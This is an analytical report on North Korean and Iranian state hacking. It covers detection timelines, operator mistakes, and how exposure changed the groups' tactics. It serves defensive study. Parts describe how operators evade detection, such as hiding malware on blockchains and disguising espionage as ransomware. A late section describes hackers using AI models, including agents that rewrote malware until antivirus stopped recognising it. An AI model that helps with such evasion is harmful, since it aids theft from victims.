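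Another operator ran 21 personas based on real people in five countries. For five of the eight American personas, the operator edited their own photograph into stolen identity documents. The photographs link those five personas and show what the operator looks like, but investigators still need the operator's name. The details on the documents belong to the victims of the identity theft, so a careless investigator could accuse one of them.

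GitLab learned more from operators who were careless with their own records. One worker used AI to turn snapshots into professional portraits but also uploaded the originals, whose metadata contained coordinates in central Moscow. The manager of another group, apparently based in Beijing, kept copies of its members' passports, which gave GitLab their names. The manager also kept performance reviews that covered earnings, party values, laundry and haircuts. These files resemble the personnel records in the Charming Kitten leak. One member, apparently more worried about the bosses than about GitLab, exchanged private messages by repeatedly overwriting a comment hidden in a large decoy project.

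### What happens after someone is named

A person facing US charges risks arrest in any country that cooperates with American police. Sanctions freeze a person's property under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from doing business with them. These measures hurt some operators more than others. Khatibi reportedly ran a company, and Park once had foreign clients, so both could lose work. A North Korean with a state job in Pyongyang and no permission to travel loses very little.

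Extradition wasn't a serious prospect for Park. A senior Justice Department official said there had been no communication with North Korea about extraditing him (Bing, Heavey and Wroughton, 2018, *U.S. Charges North Korean Hacker for WannaCry and Sony Cyber Attacks*). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) charged Park again, along with two other North Koreans, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il.

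Naming Park did not stop North Korea's hackers, who have since stolen far more than they took from Bangladesh Bank. They might have stolen even more without the charges, and nobody outside North Korea knows whether Park himself kept hacking. Rocket Kitten made only minimal changes after earlier reports about it, and Check Point found that it was still attacking people in October 2015. Group-IB, another security firm, found a North Korean network of fake developers that extended beyond the accounts GitLab had exposed. The network was still active in March 2026, the month after GitLab's report, and its operators were reusing the same accounts and portfolio sites for several identities.

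Investigators may also have reasons to delay naming anyone. On 2 June 2018, six days before Shields swore his complaint, someone logged in from a North Korean address to one of Park's real-name accounts, which was nearly eight years old. If the FBI had published its findings earlier, the group might have abandoned such accounts and the FBI would have lost a source of evidence. But while investigators wait, the companies that hackers are targeting through those accounts don't get a public warning.

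Companies can often make better use of the other details in these reports. GitLab published more than 600 email addresses and other indicators, though it warns against blocking them all automatically because some may belong to people whose accounts the operators stole or bought. In July 2025 it also found one operator's list of more than 1,000 targets. The operator had noted that 209 replied and 88 ran the malicious code. Anyone with that list could try to warn those 88 people without knowing who wrote it.

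## How long victims took to notice

Investigators who respond to an incident work from the victim's side and can sometimes establish when the intruder got in and when somebody noticed. Those two dates are the best public evidence on whether a quiet theft can succeed. The evidence is often incomplete, because logs expire and victims rarely explain what alerted them. This table lists the earliest entry dates that investigators could find, so the intruders may have got in earlier.

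| Victim (suspected attacker) | Earliest sign of entry | Noticed | What gave the intruder away | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's courts (Lazarus) | 7 January 2021 | 9 February 2023 | Antivirus software, after an update | 1,014 GB |
| South Korean defence companies (Lazarus, Andariel, Kimsuky) | October 2022 to April 2023 | For some, as late as early 2024 | Contact from police | Technical files, total unknown |
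| Kurdistan Regional Government in Iraq (BladedFeline, Iran) | 21 September 2017 | 2023 | A new backdoor, which a security firm found | Unknown |
| Critical infrastructure in the Middle East (Lemon Sandstorm, Iran) | 15 May 2023, perhaps May 2021 | By about 23 November 2024 | Unclear | Emails, amount unknown |
| US bank, airport and software company (MuddyWater) | 7 February 2026 | By 5 March 2026 | Unclear; a security firm found backdoors | Unknown, after at least one attempt to copy data |
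| South Korean electronics maker (MuddyWater) | 20 February 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Data sent out on 22 February |
| Bybit (North Korea) | More than two weeks before the theft, at a supplier | After the theft in February 2025 | Missing money | About $1.5 billion |
| Upbit (Lazarus) | Unclear | Within about a day, November 2025 | Missing money | About $30 million |
| Stryker (Handala, pro-Iranian) | Unclear | 11 March 2026 | Wiped devices and a defaced login page | Nearly 80,000 devices wiped |

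### A terabyte from the courts

The theft from South Korea's courts is the best documented case of slow detection. Asia Business Daily's *Court Computer Network Breached by North Korean Hackers* reports that investigators found malware dated 7 January 2021, but antivirus software first caught the intruders' malware on 9 February 2023. In those 25 months the intruders sent out 1,014 GB through eight servers, four of them in South Korea. The authorities blamed Lazarus because of the malware, the internet addresses and the cryptocurrency payments for rented servers.

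The country's privacy regulator dates the copying to between June 2021 and January 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Imposes 200 Million KRW Fine* (2025). An alert in the roughly five months before the copying began could therefore have prevented the whole theft. When the alert came, the copying had apparently finished. Spread over the whole period, 1,014 GB is less than 2 GB a day, which would be easy to miss on a busy network, though the intruders may have sent it in bursts. An AI model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would be about the same size as all the copied data.

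The courts' poor security made this easy. Staff had opened channels between the internal and external networks for convenience, left easily guessed initial passwords on administrator accounts, and run an internal web server without antivirus software. The case is good evidence of what a North Korean group can take from a poorly defended network, but a leading AI developer should be harder to steal from.

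A police official defended the antivirus program, saying that hackers normally check their malware against such programs before using it. He attributed the detection, which took two years, to an update. Antivirus companies base updates partly on malware that researchers have found elsewhere, so this may be one way an operator's exposure eventually helps a victim.

Even then, the courts were slow to recognise the theft. Staff deleted the malware and saw signs of a data leak in April 2023. When South Korean media described the attack that November, the Supreme Court said it had found no leak of documents, according to Korea Daily's *A year later, top court finally admits North Korea may have hacked*. The courts didn't report the leak until December. Police started investigating on 5 December, almost ten months after the antivirus alert.

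Most of the evidence was lost because of the delay. Seven of the eight servers no longer held any trace of the files. On the eighth, police recovered 5,171 files totalling 4.7 GB, or 0.46% of the stolen data. Those files alone contained personal details of 17,998 people, including medical certificates and statements about debts. The courts know roughly how much data they lost but not what most of it was, so they can't warn everyone affected.

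### Years inside other networks

Some South Korean defence companies didn't know that hackers had broken in until police contacted them. Police and other agencies inspected the industry from 15 January to 16 February 2024, according to the Korean National Police Agency's press release *경찰청･방위사업청 등 관계기관 합동 특별점검을 통해 북한의 케이(K)-방산업체 해킹 공격 규명* (2024), which describes three attacks.

In the first, Lazarus had access to a company's outer network from November 2022. It reached the internal network through a connection left open for testing, then copied material from six computers to a cloud server abroad. In the second, which began around October 2022, Andariel took over accounts at a firm that maintained servers for defence subcontractors. Some of the firm's staff used the same password for private email and for work. In the third, between April and July 2023, Kimsuky exploited a flaw in a subcontractor's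 mail server that let anyone download large attachments without logging in, so there was no malware or unusual login for antivirus software or an administrator to detect.

The police don't say which of these companies were unaware. If the Lazarus victim was one of them, it went about 14 months without noticing. Police attributed the attacks based on internet addresses, malware and the hackers' relay server setup, and then helped the companies protect themselves, but only after the hackers had stolen the technical files.

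South Korean companies, as well as the courts, have suffered terabyte-sized thefts. South China Morning Post's *‘Alarming’: North Korea’s hackers target South’s defence technology to fund weapons programme* reports that Seoul police, working with the FBI, found Andariel had taken 1.2 TB from companies, including plans for laser anti-aircraft weapons.

The longest Iranian case involves BladedFeline, a group that the security firm ESET believes, with medium confidence, is part of APT34. ESET discovered BladedFeline in 2023, when the group installed a new backdoor on Kurdish diplomatic officials' computers. The oldest tools on the Kurdish government's machines dated from September 2017. ESET believes the group kept its access throughout, although there are gaps of nearly two years between some of the tools ESET found.

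BladedFeline's operators left signs that their victims could have seen. The 2023 backdoor was in the Windows startup folder, and its traffic was unencrypted. A later backdoor, Whisper, received orders through hacked mailboxes, where it created a mail-sorting rule with the misspelled name "MicosoftDefaultRules". The operators also falsified Whisper's build dates, using 2080 for one copy and 2090 for another, which made them more conspicuous than a false date from the previous year would have been.

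Somebody in Iraq's government may eventually have become suspicious. In February and March 2024, a user in Iraq uploaded Whisper and related malware to VirusTotal, a site that checks files with many antivirus programs, and ESET thinks the files came from a government victim. But ESET's discovery of the group in 2023 wasn't enough to remove it. The group then installed an updated backdoor on a Kurdish government system in June 2023, Whisper in January 2024, and two tunnelling programs in February 2024.

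In May 2025 the security firm Fortinet described an intrusion into critical infrastructure in the Middle East, which it linked to the Iranian group Lemon Sandstorm. The Hacker News (2025) says the intrusion lasted nearly two years, from May 2023 to February 2025, but that period includes the intruders' attempts to get back in after the victim had begun shutting them out around 23 November 2024. The dwell time was therefore closer to 18 months. It could have been three and a half years, since Arabian Reseller's *FortiGuard Reveals Prolonged Cyberattack on Middle East Infrastructure* mentions signs of compromise from May 2021.

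The intruders took emails, but Fortinet suspects they also wanted to keep their access for future use, which would require avoiding detection indefinitely. Someone who wanted a single file could leave once it was copied, giving the victim far fewer chances to notice.

### A month, a week and two days

Researchers caught MuddyWater much sooner in early 2026. The group had installed backdoors in the networks of a US bank, a US airport, non-profit organisations and the Israeli branch of an American software company that supplies the defence and aerospace industries. Cybersecurity Dive dates the first backdoor to 7 February and others to 14 February. The security firm Symantec published its findings on 5 March, according to SC Media's *Iranian APT group MuddyWater targets multiple US companies* (2026), so its researchers had noticed within 26 days of the first installation. Each victim may have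 learned of its own intrusion before or after Symantec did.

Even detection this fast may not prevent a theft. The intruders tried to copy the software company's data to a cloud storage account with Rclone, a free file-copying program. Symantec found the backdoor and the copying command within a month, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that it wasn't known whether the copying had succeeded.

MuddyWater also signed a backdoor found at the airport and a non-profit with the same digital certificate as earlier malware linked to the group. Once researchers know about such a certificate, security software can block any program signed with it, so this mistake could have helped protect the victims as well as identify the attacker. It's unclear whether the certificate led Symantec to the backdoor or only helped to identify its owner.

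The same group spent a week inside a large South Korean electronics maker that February. Symantec's *Seedworm* (2026), whose title is Symantec's name for MuddyWater, reconstructs the intrusion from activity on one computer. On 20 February a script listed the machine's users and antivirus products, and about 12 minutes later the intruders took a screenshot. They then stole passwords in several ways, including by displaying the standard Windows login box and saving what the user typed. On 22 February they sent data out through a public file-transfer service. The last activity was on 27 February.

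The manufacturer had two days to prevent that first loss, or possibly slightly longer, because a script was already running when Symantec's record begins. Nobody knows how the script got there. Symantec doesn't say what raised the alert or whether the manufacturer noticed anything during the week.

Hunt.io's scanner was able to read MuddyWater's open server that same week. South Korea wasn't among the countries that researchers identified as the server's targets, so even someone who had read every file on the day it became visible would have had no obvious reason to warn this manufacturer.

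### Missing money and wiped machines

Thieves took about 45 billion won ($30 million) from Upbit, South Korea's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 27 November 2025. By the next day, officials suspected Lazarus and planned an inspection, according to Bloomberg's *North Korea Suspected of $30 Million Crypto Hack, Yonhap Says* (2025). An exchange keeps an exact record of how much money it should have, but a court has no comparable way to count the copies of its files.

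A quick theft may follow a much longer intrusion that the victim missed. The thieves compromised a developer at Bybit's wallet supplier more than two weeks before they stole from the exchange. The $1.5 billion loss was hard to overlook, but nothing was missing during those two weeks. If the thieves had wanted the supplier's source code, they might have copied it and left without causing such an obvious loss.

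The attack on Stryker, an American maker of medical devices, on 11 March 2026 was hard to miss. Employees in several countries reported that someone had wiped their work computers and phones during the night, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The attackers put the logo of Handala, which presents itself as a pro-Iranian activist group, on the company's login page. The security company SOCRadar cites a news report that they wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. The outage and Handala's claim of responsibility were public by that evening, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026).

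According to The Record, Stryker told the US securities regulator that it had found no malware or ransomware, and experts think the attackers used Microsoft Intune, a service for managing employees' devices. SOCRadar describes reports, which Stryker hasn't confirmed, that the attackers took over one administrator's account and created another with full powers. If the reports are right, the new account was a warning sign that appeared before the damage. We can't tell how long Stryker had to act on it, because it is unclear when the attackers got in.

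In these cases the victims noticed the damage rather than the intrusion itself. Such cases therefore don't support much optimism about detecting spies, who have no reason to cause damage. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) of Mandiant reports the same division across the company's investigations, with criminals aiming for immediate impact and espionage groups trying to stay as long as possible.

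The purpose of an intrusion can also change when one group passes its access to another. Among the criminals Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time between one group's entry and a second group's was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. There is no evidence that North Korea's cryptocurrency thieves pass access to its spies this way. If they did, a company that treated an infected laptop as a minor problem because the malware usually looks for cryptocurrency would have very little time to correct the mistake.

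### Haste that a victim can see

An operator can work fast without attracting attention. Someone who logs in with a valid password and copies a database in an hour may look like an employee doing urgent work. Haste becomes detectable when the operator saves time by doing something unusual on a system the victim monitors.

Mass password guessing is easy to detect if somebody has set up an alert, because a login system can record every failure. MuddyWater has used it, and the operator who attacked Oman apparently did too. South Korea's Onnara platform recorded many failed logins, but they triggered no alert during nearly three years of intrusion.

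MuddyWater also quickly adopts attack code that others have published for newly disclosed flaws. The operators don't have to find their own flaws, but defenders can study the same code to learn what to look for. Such speed is no longer unusual. Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit flaws an average of seven days before the software's maker releases a fix. A group that waits for public code is slow by that standard, and probably easier to detect.

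Off-the-shelf tools such as Rclone and remote desktop programs are harder to interpret. They save an operator the work of writing malware, and monitoring software can flag them on a machine where nobody should need them. But many administrators use them too, so the operator may have chosen them to blend in. Symantec thinks MuddyWater sent the Korean manufacturer's data through a public file-transfer site for the same reason, since the quickest method may also be the hardest to notice on a network that already uses such services.

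The operators in that intrusion left signs of hurry. They ran several password-stealing tools on one computer in a short time, and their malware repeated the same brief commands about every 90 seconds for an hour at a time. Symantec says the pace of MuddyWater's activity in early 2026 fits an operator under pressure to deliver. But it also says the group has better habits than it did two or three years earlier, and that the extra password tools may have been backups in case security software blocked one.

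War may have added to the pressure. Check Point Research (2026) describes three waves of attacks within a few months by Nimbus Manticore, an IRGC-affiliated group that mainly targets defence, aviation and telecoms companies. The group introduced several new techniques, including malware written with AI help. More attacks give defenders more chances to catch one, but new techniques can get past alarms built for old ones.

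Quotas, earnings leaderboards and performance records give operators a reason to hurry. This probably helps explain why North Korea's fake remote workers send out so many job applications, although each employer sees only one or two of the applications. There is little evidence that quotas have made hackers easier to detect once inside a network.

In none of the cases described here is a hurried action known to have set off an alert that stopped a theft. The only alerts we can explain came from antivirus software, which caught malware in the Korean courts and blocked a disguised task in Oman, but neither prevented the loss. We can conclude that haste often fails to give intruders away. We can't estimate how often it does expose them, because these cases leave out defenders' successes. A company that notices thousands of failed logins and locks the accounts the same morning has no breach to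 report, so its success doesn't become a public case.

### What the averages leave out

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the firm's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and the same for North Korean remote workers.

Half of the remote workers Mandiant investigated went undetected for about four months or longer, even though such workers are often careless and deal directly with their employers. Their main advantage is that the employer has given them a login and expects them to use it. The espionage figure covers groups from every country, so groups that are better at hiding than MuddyWater or Kimsuky may have raised it.

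Victims were the first to find evidence of an intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's cases, and outsiders told them in another 34%. In the remaining 14%, they heard from the attacker. That share rises to 44% for ransomware, because the attackers have to make contact to demand payment. Spies have no need to do so, which leaves an espionage victim to rely on its own staff or an outsider. Intruders had been inside for a median of nine days when victims found them, compared with 25 days when an outsider told the victim. Even nine days would have been a week too late for the Korean electronics maker.

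All these figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found. Suppose hackers break into nine companies. Five notice, after 3, 8, 14, 40 and 200 days, and the other four never do. The median is 14 days for the five discovered intrusions but 200 days for all nine, because the four undiscovered ones last longer than any of the others. An investigator who saw only the five could not tell from their durations that the other four existed.

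We don't know what proportion of intrusions go undiscovered, so we can't correct Mandiant's figures in the same way. The figures probably also leave out many short intrusions, since a company that removes an intruder within an hour doesn't usually hire Mandiant. Leaving these out raises the published median, but it has no bearing on the undiscovered intrusions. Stykas found stolen passwords that still worked, and many of the organisations they belonged to were probably missing from such statistics because nobody had yet discovered the intrusions.

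Poor records can make a measured dwell time shorter than the real one. The 25 months measured for the Korean courts start from the oldest malware investigators found, because the security records from the time of entry were gone. Mandiant warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, although cases involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted an average of 393 days. (Those cases weren't necessarily North Korean or Iranian.) An organisation with 90 days of logs that finds an intruder after a year can't look up how they got in. If the intruder copied one file in the first week and left, there may be no evidence of the theft.

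## Whether exposure has made the operators more careful

Researchers publish much of what they find, and the hackers can read it. If the hackers correct their mistakes, we can infer less about the next intrusion from past cases. Some North Korean and Iranian groups have clearly learned from being exposed, but they have mostly learned how to keep operating afterward. They have been much slower to change the habits that let researchers identify them.

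### Operators who looked themselves up

The best before-and-after evidence comes from a September 2025 study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, and Validin, which runs a searchable database of internet servers. On 11 March 2025, Validin published an article about servers linked to Lazarus. The next day, people from the Contagious Interview campaign opened nine free Validin accounts within about 15 minutes. One gave the reason "I will use this for phishing check".

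Several of them connected through Astrill VPN. Five used email addresses that the researchers were already tracking, because the operators had left those addresses in exposed files on their malware servers. Validin soon blocked the accounts. When the operators came back two weeks later, Validin left one new account open to watch what they did.

The operators' first search in Validin's logs was for "TalentCheck", the title of several of the campaign's fake hiring sites. Maltrail, a free public list of malicious addresses, had published that title about a day earlier. The operators searched for some entries within an hour of Maltrail listing them. After one operator looked up a domain and apparently posted the link in Slack, four colleagues opened it within two minutes.

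The operators therefore knew which details gave their servers away, but SentinelLABS and Validin saw only scattered changes. A few hours after searching for "SkillMaster", another site title, the operators changed it to "SkillUp" on one site but left it on others. Some of their new servers exposed folders and logs, including records of tests the operators had run on their own fake interviews under names such as "Lazaro".

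The operators took more care when buying domains. On 25 March someone looked up skillquestions.com less than eight minutes before registering it. The site went up in April and was still online on 13 May. SentinelLABS and Validin think the operators wanted domains that nobody had yet reported as malicious. Security software often blocks reported domains, so this check makes victims less likely to get a warning, but it doesn't hide who runs the site.

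The researchers could watch only people who used Validin, so they might have missed changes elsewhere. But the operators had the relevant information within hours and didn't fix most of the problem, so ignorance can't explain all their lapses.

### Separate tools and public ledgers

North Korea may also have organised its malware so that exposure does less damage. DomainTools' *DPRK Malware Modularity* (2026) describes separate sets of tools for spying, theft and sabotage. Kimsuky's spying tools are meant to stay unnoticed for months or years, and often run only in a computer's memory, where they leave fewer traces. Lazarus's tools for stealing money work quickly, and their operators expect to lose them. If researchers expose one set, teams using the others can carry on. DomainTools thinks Iranian groups are less systematic, reusing a smaller set of tools and changing them mainly after they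 are exposed.

The separation between the North Korean teams' tools is incomplete. According to DomainTools, the tools still share encryption routines and designs, and their operators favour the same hosting companies and domain sellers. It's also hard to show that the separation was a deliberate response to exposure, because teams with different jobs would write different tools anyway. DomainTools associates Andariel with sabotage, which doesn't fit well with the South Korean police's claim that the group stole weapons plans.

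One technical change, the use of public blockchains, is easier to connect to the loss of servers. Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson (2025) report in *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* that a Contagious Interview group has stored malware on them since February 2025. Google, where they work, had not seen a state-backed group do this before. The victim's coding test starts a small program that reads a smart contract on the BNB Smart Chain blockchain. The contract supplies a second program, which reads data from Ethereum transactions and obtains the InvisibleFerret backdoor. No hosting company can delete data stored on these blockchains, which is also why MuddyWater put its server address on Ethereum.

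Reading the contract creates no transaction, so the blockchain doesn't record which victims read it. The operators changed the contract more than 20 times in its first four months, for an average of $1.37 each time. But each change stays on the public blockchain, where researchers can study it. The malware also reaches the blockchains through lookup services run by ordinary companies, and those companies can block it. Kojusner and colleagues say some of them acted quickly when Google contacted them, but several others didn't respond.

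The victim's work probably affects whether they would notice this traffic, because a request to a blockchain service would look normal on a cryptocurrency developer's computer but odd on a hospital receptionist's.

### MuddyWater's ransomware disguise

MuddyWater has tried more directly to hide its identity. Rapid7's *Muddying the Tracks* (2026) describes an intrusion in early 2026 that at first looked like the work of Chaos, a criminal operation that provides ransomware to affiliates. The attackers contacted employees through Microsoft Teams and persuaded them to share their screens. They told them to type their passwords into text files with names like "credentials.txt" and to add the attackers' devices to their two-step login settings.

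The attackers used those accounts to reach a server that managed the company's logins. They installed remote-access programs and a backdoor, then copied data out. They emailed several employees to announce the theft and included a link for negotiating a payment. A matching entry appeared on the site where Chaos threatens to publish stolen data, with the victim's name hidden behind a countdown.

The attackers' imitation of a Chaos ransomware attack was incomplete. Chaos affiliates normally encrypt a victim's files, but these attackers encrypted nothing. A second email told employees to find a note on their desktops with login details for a private chat, but Rapid7 searched all the company's machines and found no such note. The attackers did later publish the stolen data, which the victim confirmed was genuine.

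The lack of encryption is only weak evidence of a disguise, because ordinary criminals sometimes skip it too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one who may have attacked 17 organisations in a month and relied entirely on threats to publish their data.

The malware contained better evidence. The attackers signed its first program with a certificate in the name "Donald Gay", which researchers had connected to another MuddyWater campaign in reports from March and April 2026. The program contacted a server at moonzonet.com, which researchers had also linked to MuddyWater early that year. Rapid7 also recognised the group's use of Teams to approach targets and its way of running hidden code. It attributes the intrusion to MuddyWater with moderate confidence.

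That level of confidence seems right. A shared certificate is good evidence, but MuddyWater appears to have bought malware from criminals before, and a criminal supplier could sign programs for several customers.

Some evidence suggests that earlier exposure prompted the disguise. In late 2025 researchers linked MuddyWater to an attack on an Israeli organisation that involved a different ransomware brand, Qilin, and publicly blamed Iran's intelligence ministry. Rapid7 thinks it plausible that the group switched to Chaos as a result. If so, it changed the brand but kept sharing certificates and servers between operations. The reports that identified the certificate may have come out after the intrusion, so the group did not necessarily ignore a public warning about it.

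The backdoor's author was careless too, disguising the words the program used to recognise an analyst's virtual machine but leaving its commands and file paths readable. The author also concealed the program's use of a Windows function that it listed openly elsewhere. The attackers still got the data out, although Rapid7 says that these flaws gave security software plenty to detect and that its investigation confirmed this.

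Posing as a criminal also meant telling the victim about the theft. Rapid7 suggests the ransom demand may have been meant to keep defenders busy while the remote-access programs stayed in place. This could help a spy who expects to be noticed and wants to be mistaken for someone else, but it would be a bad choice for a thief who wants the theft to go undetected.

### From one infection to a staff scoreboard

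*Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes how investigating a single infection led Expel to the internal records of HexagonalRodent, the North Korean team that robs individual cryptocurrency developers. In October 2025 Expel investigated malware called BeaverTail on a customer's network. One of the servers connected with the malware had an exposed file-transfer service, where Expel found the code for a control panel that operators used to search and download stolen passwords.

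Control panels like this run partly in the operator's web browser, so anyone who obtains that part of the code can see how the panel works without logging in. Expel rebuilt the panel with invented data. Over the next several weeks, it found related servers and three more panels. One let operators control a victim's screen and keyboard, and another let them browse files and run commands.

The last panel listed cryptocurrency wallets by team and by member, but had no feature for withdrawing money. Hutchins concludes that managers used it to track their staff's performance. Each copy of OtterCookie, another of the group's programs, contains a team number and a second value that probably identifies the operator. These labels presumably let managers credit the right person, but they also let Expel sort the malware by team.

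A configuration mistake then exposed the scoreboard's database. It contained 26,584 wallets from 2,726 infected developers' computers, and 31 campaign numbers divided among six teams. If each number belongs to one person, HexagonalRodent has 31 operators. The wallets added in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million. Hutchins couldn't tell how much of this the group stole, because many owners protected their wallets with separate hardware devices. But money from at least 13 wallets reached an address already known to be North Korean.

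HexagonalRodent is the clearest example of operators changing their behaviour after getting caught, though it was exposed in a different way. Job candidates had begun asking AI models to check the group's coding tests, and the models often found the malware easily. Several candidates then publicly identified the fake recruiters. This is probably why members of the group started checking their own tests with AI models. They had a strong reason to do so, since they lost victims when candidates became suspicious.

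Hutchins doesn't measure how well this worked, but he reports that when a few people opened the tests on work computers, leading security products raised no immediate alarm. The alerts came much later, after the products' makers had added rules for the attackers' server addresses. Outsiders' knowledge of the servers helped these victims detect the infection, but too late to protect anything the malware had already copied.

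Hutchins thinks the group avoided detection partly by luck. It wrote its malware in NodeJS and Python, which are unusual for malware but common on programmers' computers, so security software had trouble telling the malware apart from a developer's own work.

An infected programmer can also endanger people who use their software. On 9 March 2026, OtterCookie infected someone with the same full name as the developer of fast-draft, an add-on for a code editor. Nine days later, a blog post revealed that someone had used the add-on to spread malware. The malware contacted a server that Expel had already linked to HexagonalRodent.

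### What AI tools hide, and from whom

AI tools can hide some of the weaknesses that employers and job candidates used to notice, such as poor English and an inability to do the work. Anthropic found that North Korea's fake remote workers used its Claude models to write résumés, prepare for interviews, answer colleagues and produce code. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. Anthropic's reconstructed examples include questions about how to use Outlook and what a smiley face means.

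Anthropic concludes that these workers couldn't do basic technical tasks without AI. That may be too strong, because people ask for help with what they find difficult, and Anthropic couldn't see the work these workers did alone. But their employers evidently accepted the results.

HexagonalRodent used AI to create portraits and websites for fake companies, one of which it registered in Mexico. It also had AI write two new hacking tools. Expel confirmed this because an operator accidentally leaked some of the prompts, and the code was full of emojis, which programmers rarely type by hand. Hutchins had expected AI to be little help to weak malware writers, because models learn mostly from well-documented techniques that security products already recognise. He partly changed his mind after seeing how many people HexagonalRodent had infected. Most of its targets use personal computers with little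 or no security software, so the malware didn't have to be especially good.

More capable hackers can use AI to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it was no longer recognised. North Korean or Iranian operators could copy this method, and might also have an agent check their servers for open folders. That would remove one of their most common lapses without the operators becoming more disciplined. Anthropic also warns that investigators can no longer judge who is behind an operation by how sophisticated it looks.

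Hackers who use a hosted model, as HexagonalRodent did, leave records with the company that runs it. OpenAI could see that the group had asked about recovering passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and that its models had refused or redirected the more openly malicious requests. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and could examine what each had done. Victims don't see these records, so they depend on the AI company to recognise the intrusion and warn them.

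A company can sometimes act before any harm occurs. In October 2024 someone from Contagious Interview opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic says its automated checks banned two of them immediately, and the operators abandoned the other two without entering a prompt. They had used internet addresses and domains that other researchers had already reported. Reusing an address rarely gets operators caught at once, but it did here because Anthropic could compare their addresses with known ones. Contagious Interview carried on without Claude and developed new malware.

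Operators can avoid some of this scrutiny by stealing API keys, the codes that let software use a model through a customer's account. Their activity then appears at first to come from the customer. Anthropic found that criminals had used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

An operator who runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, leaves no prompts with a model provider. The operator may still have to rent a powerful computer, which creates a payment and login record, but the hosting firm wouldn't normally see the prompts. Using an open model means giving up some capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the best open models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

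AISI tested models on short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model it tested, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. Because the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, the results indicate how well these models can break in but provide very little evidence about whether they can do so without being detected.

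### Quotas and priorities

SentinelLABS and Validin suggest why operators who read about their own mistakes might not correct them. North Korea gives its hacking teams annual revenue targets, which encourage colleagues to compete. An operator who changes the title of one fake hiring site may keep it running while a colleague's site goes down. Fixing the whole campaign would take time and help the colleague as much as the operator.

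HexagonalRodent's scoreboard would reward similar behaviour. It recorded wallets and their balances, so an operator who spent a day securing a database would have nothing to add to it. Such a team would accept exposure as a routine part of its work.

Revenue targets can't explain every failure to tighten security after exposure, because Charming Kitten, which mainly spies, left servers and working passwords in place for weeks after its files leaked. Its members may have had little reason to care unless a manager punished them or they lost access to a target.

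Uren (2026), in *Being a North Korean Hacker Is About to Be Less Fun*, expects North Korea to tighten its control over its hackers after reports that former military intelligence operatives hacked the country's own banks for personal gain. Fake remote workers already face strict quotas and screen monitoring. Hackers seem to have had more freedom, though Uren's evidence for this dates from 2014. But rules against embezzlement wouldn't necessarily make hackers more careful with foreign servers, and closer supervision would create more internal records that someone could leak.

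A government that badly wanted one particular file might assign better operators and give them more time. This is an inference, because there is no public evidence of how North Korea or Iran would staff such a mission. But North Korea probably has better operators. Hutchins contrasts HexagonalRodent with two other North Korean groups that carry out sophisticated, carefully targeted intrusions into large cryptocurrency exchanges. An operator judged on a single theft would also have more reason to avoid triggering an alert than one judged on hundreds of infected laptops.

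Even a specialised espionage team might make mistakes, but those mistakes wouldn't necessarily expose it. BladedFeline left conspicuous clues in the Kurdish government's network, yet apparently kept its access for years.

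## What known mistakes can tell us about operations nobody has found

Researchers often catch North Korean and Iranian hackers, but the public cases include only the operations that somebody found, so we can't conclude from them alone that someone would catch the theft of anything really important. We know about BladedFeline's years in the Kurdish government's network only because ESET eventually came across the group.

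### A hundred invented operations

Suppose a country's hackers carry out 100 operations, 60 of them careless and 40 careful. (These numbers are invented.) If half of the careless operations and 5% of the careful ones become public, people will know about 30 careless operations and two careful ones. Careless operations will then make up 94% of the known cases, although they are only 60% of the total. Of the 68 operations that stay hidden, 38 are careful and 30 are careless.

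We can't correct the 94% using the public cases alone, because very different histories could produce the same 32 cases. If 94 of the 100 operations were careless and each operation had a 32% chance of becoming public, we would again expect to know about 30 careless ones and two careful ones. We would expect the same result if there had been 60 careless operations and 200 careful ones, and half of the careless ones and 1% of the careful ones had become public. The true careless share is 94% in the first history and 23% in the second.

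An operation can also become public long after the theft. Suppose victims notice 20 of the original 100 operations in time to stop them, 12 by careless hackers and eight by careful ones. Careless hackers are then ten times as likely as careful ones to end up in a public report, but no more likely to be stopped.

### How an intrusion becomes public

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe how investigators work out who was responsible for an intrusion. Investigators use technical traces to establish how it happened, combine these with other information to understand what kind of operation it was, and then judge who ordered it and why. Their answers usually become less certain with each step, because they rely less on traces and more on judgement.

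An investigation usually starts when someone finds a technical sign of an intrusion, such as a file or address already known to be malicious. As Rid and Buchanan point out, an organisation that sees no obvious damage may ignore the intrusion or investigate only part of it. Cases that start with the victim will therefore tend to involve noisy intrusions, while those that start with an outsider finding an exposed server will tend to involve careless operators. A quiet theft by a careful operator is unlikely to be discovered either way.

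Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing published evidence generally came from operators making mistakes or overlooking the traces their methods would leave. Almost all their examples came from security companies' reports, and they had no access to secret government work. They still conclude that attackers "reliably make mistakes" and that the perfect cyber attack is as elusive as the perfect crime. But nobody would have reported a perfect cyber attack, so its absence from their examples is very weak evidence that none has happened.

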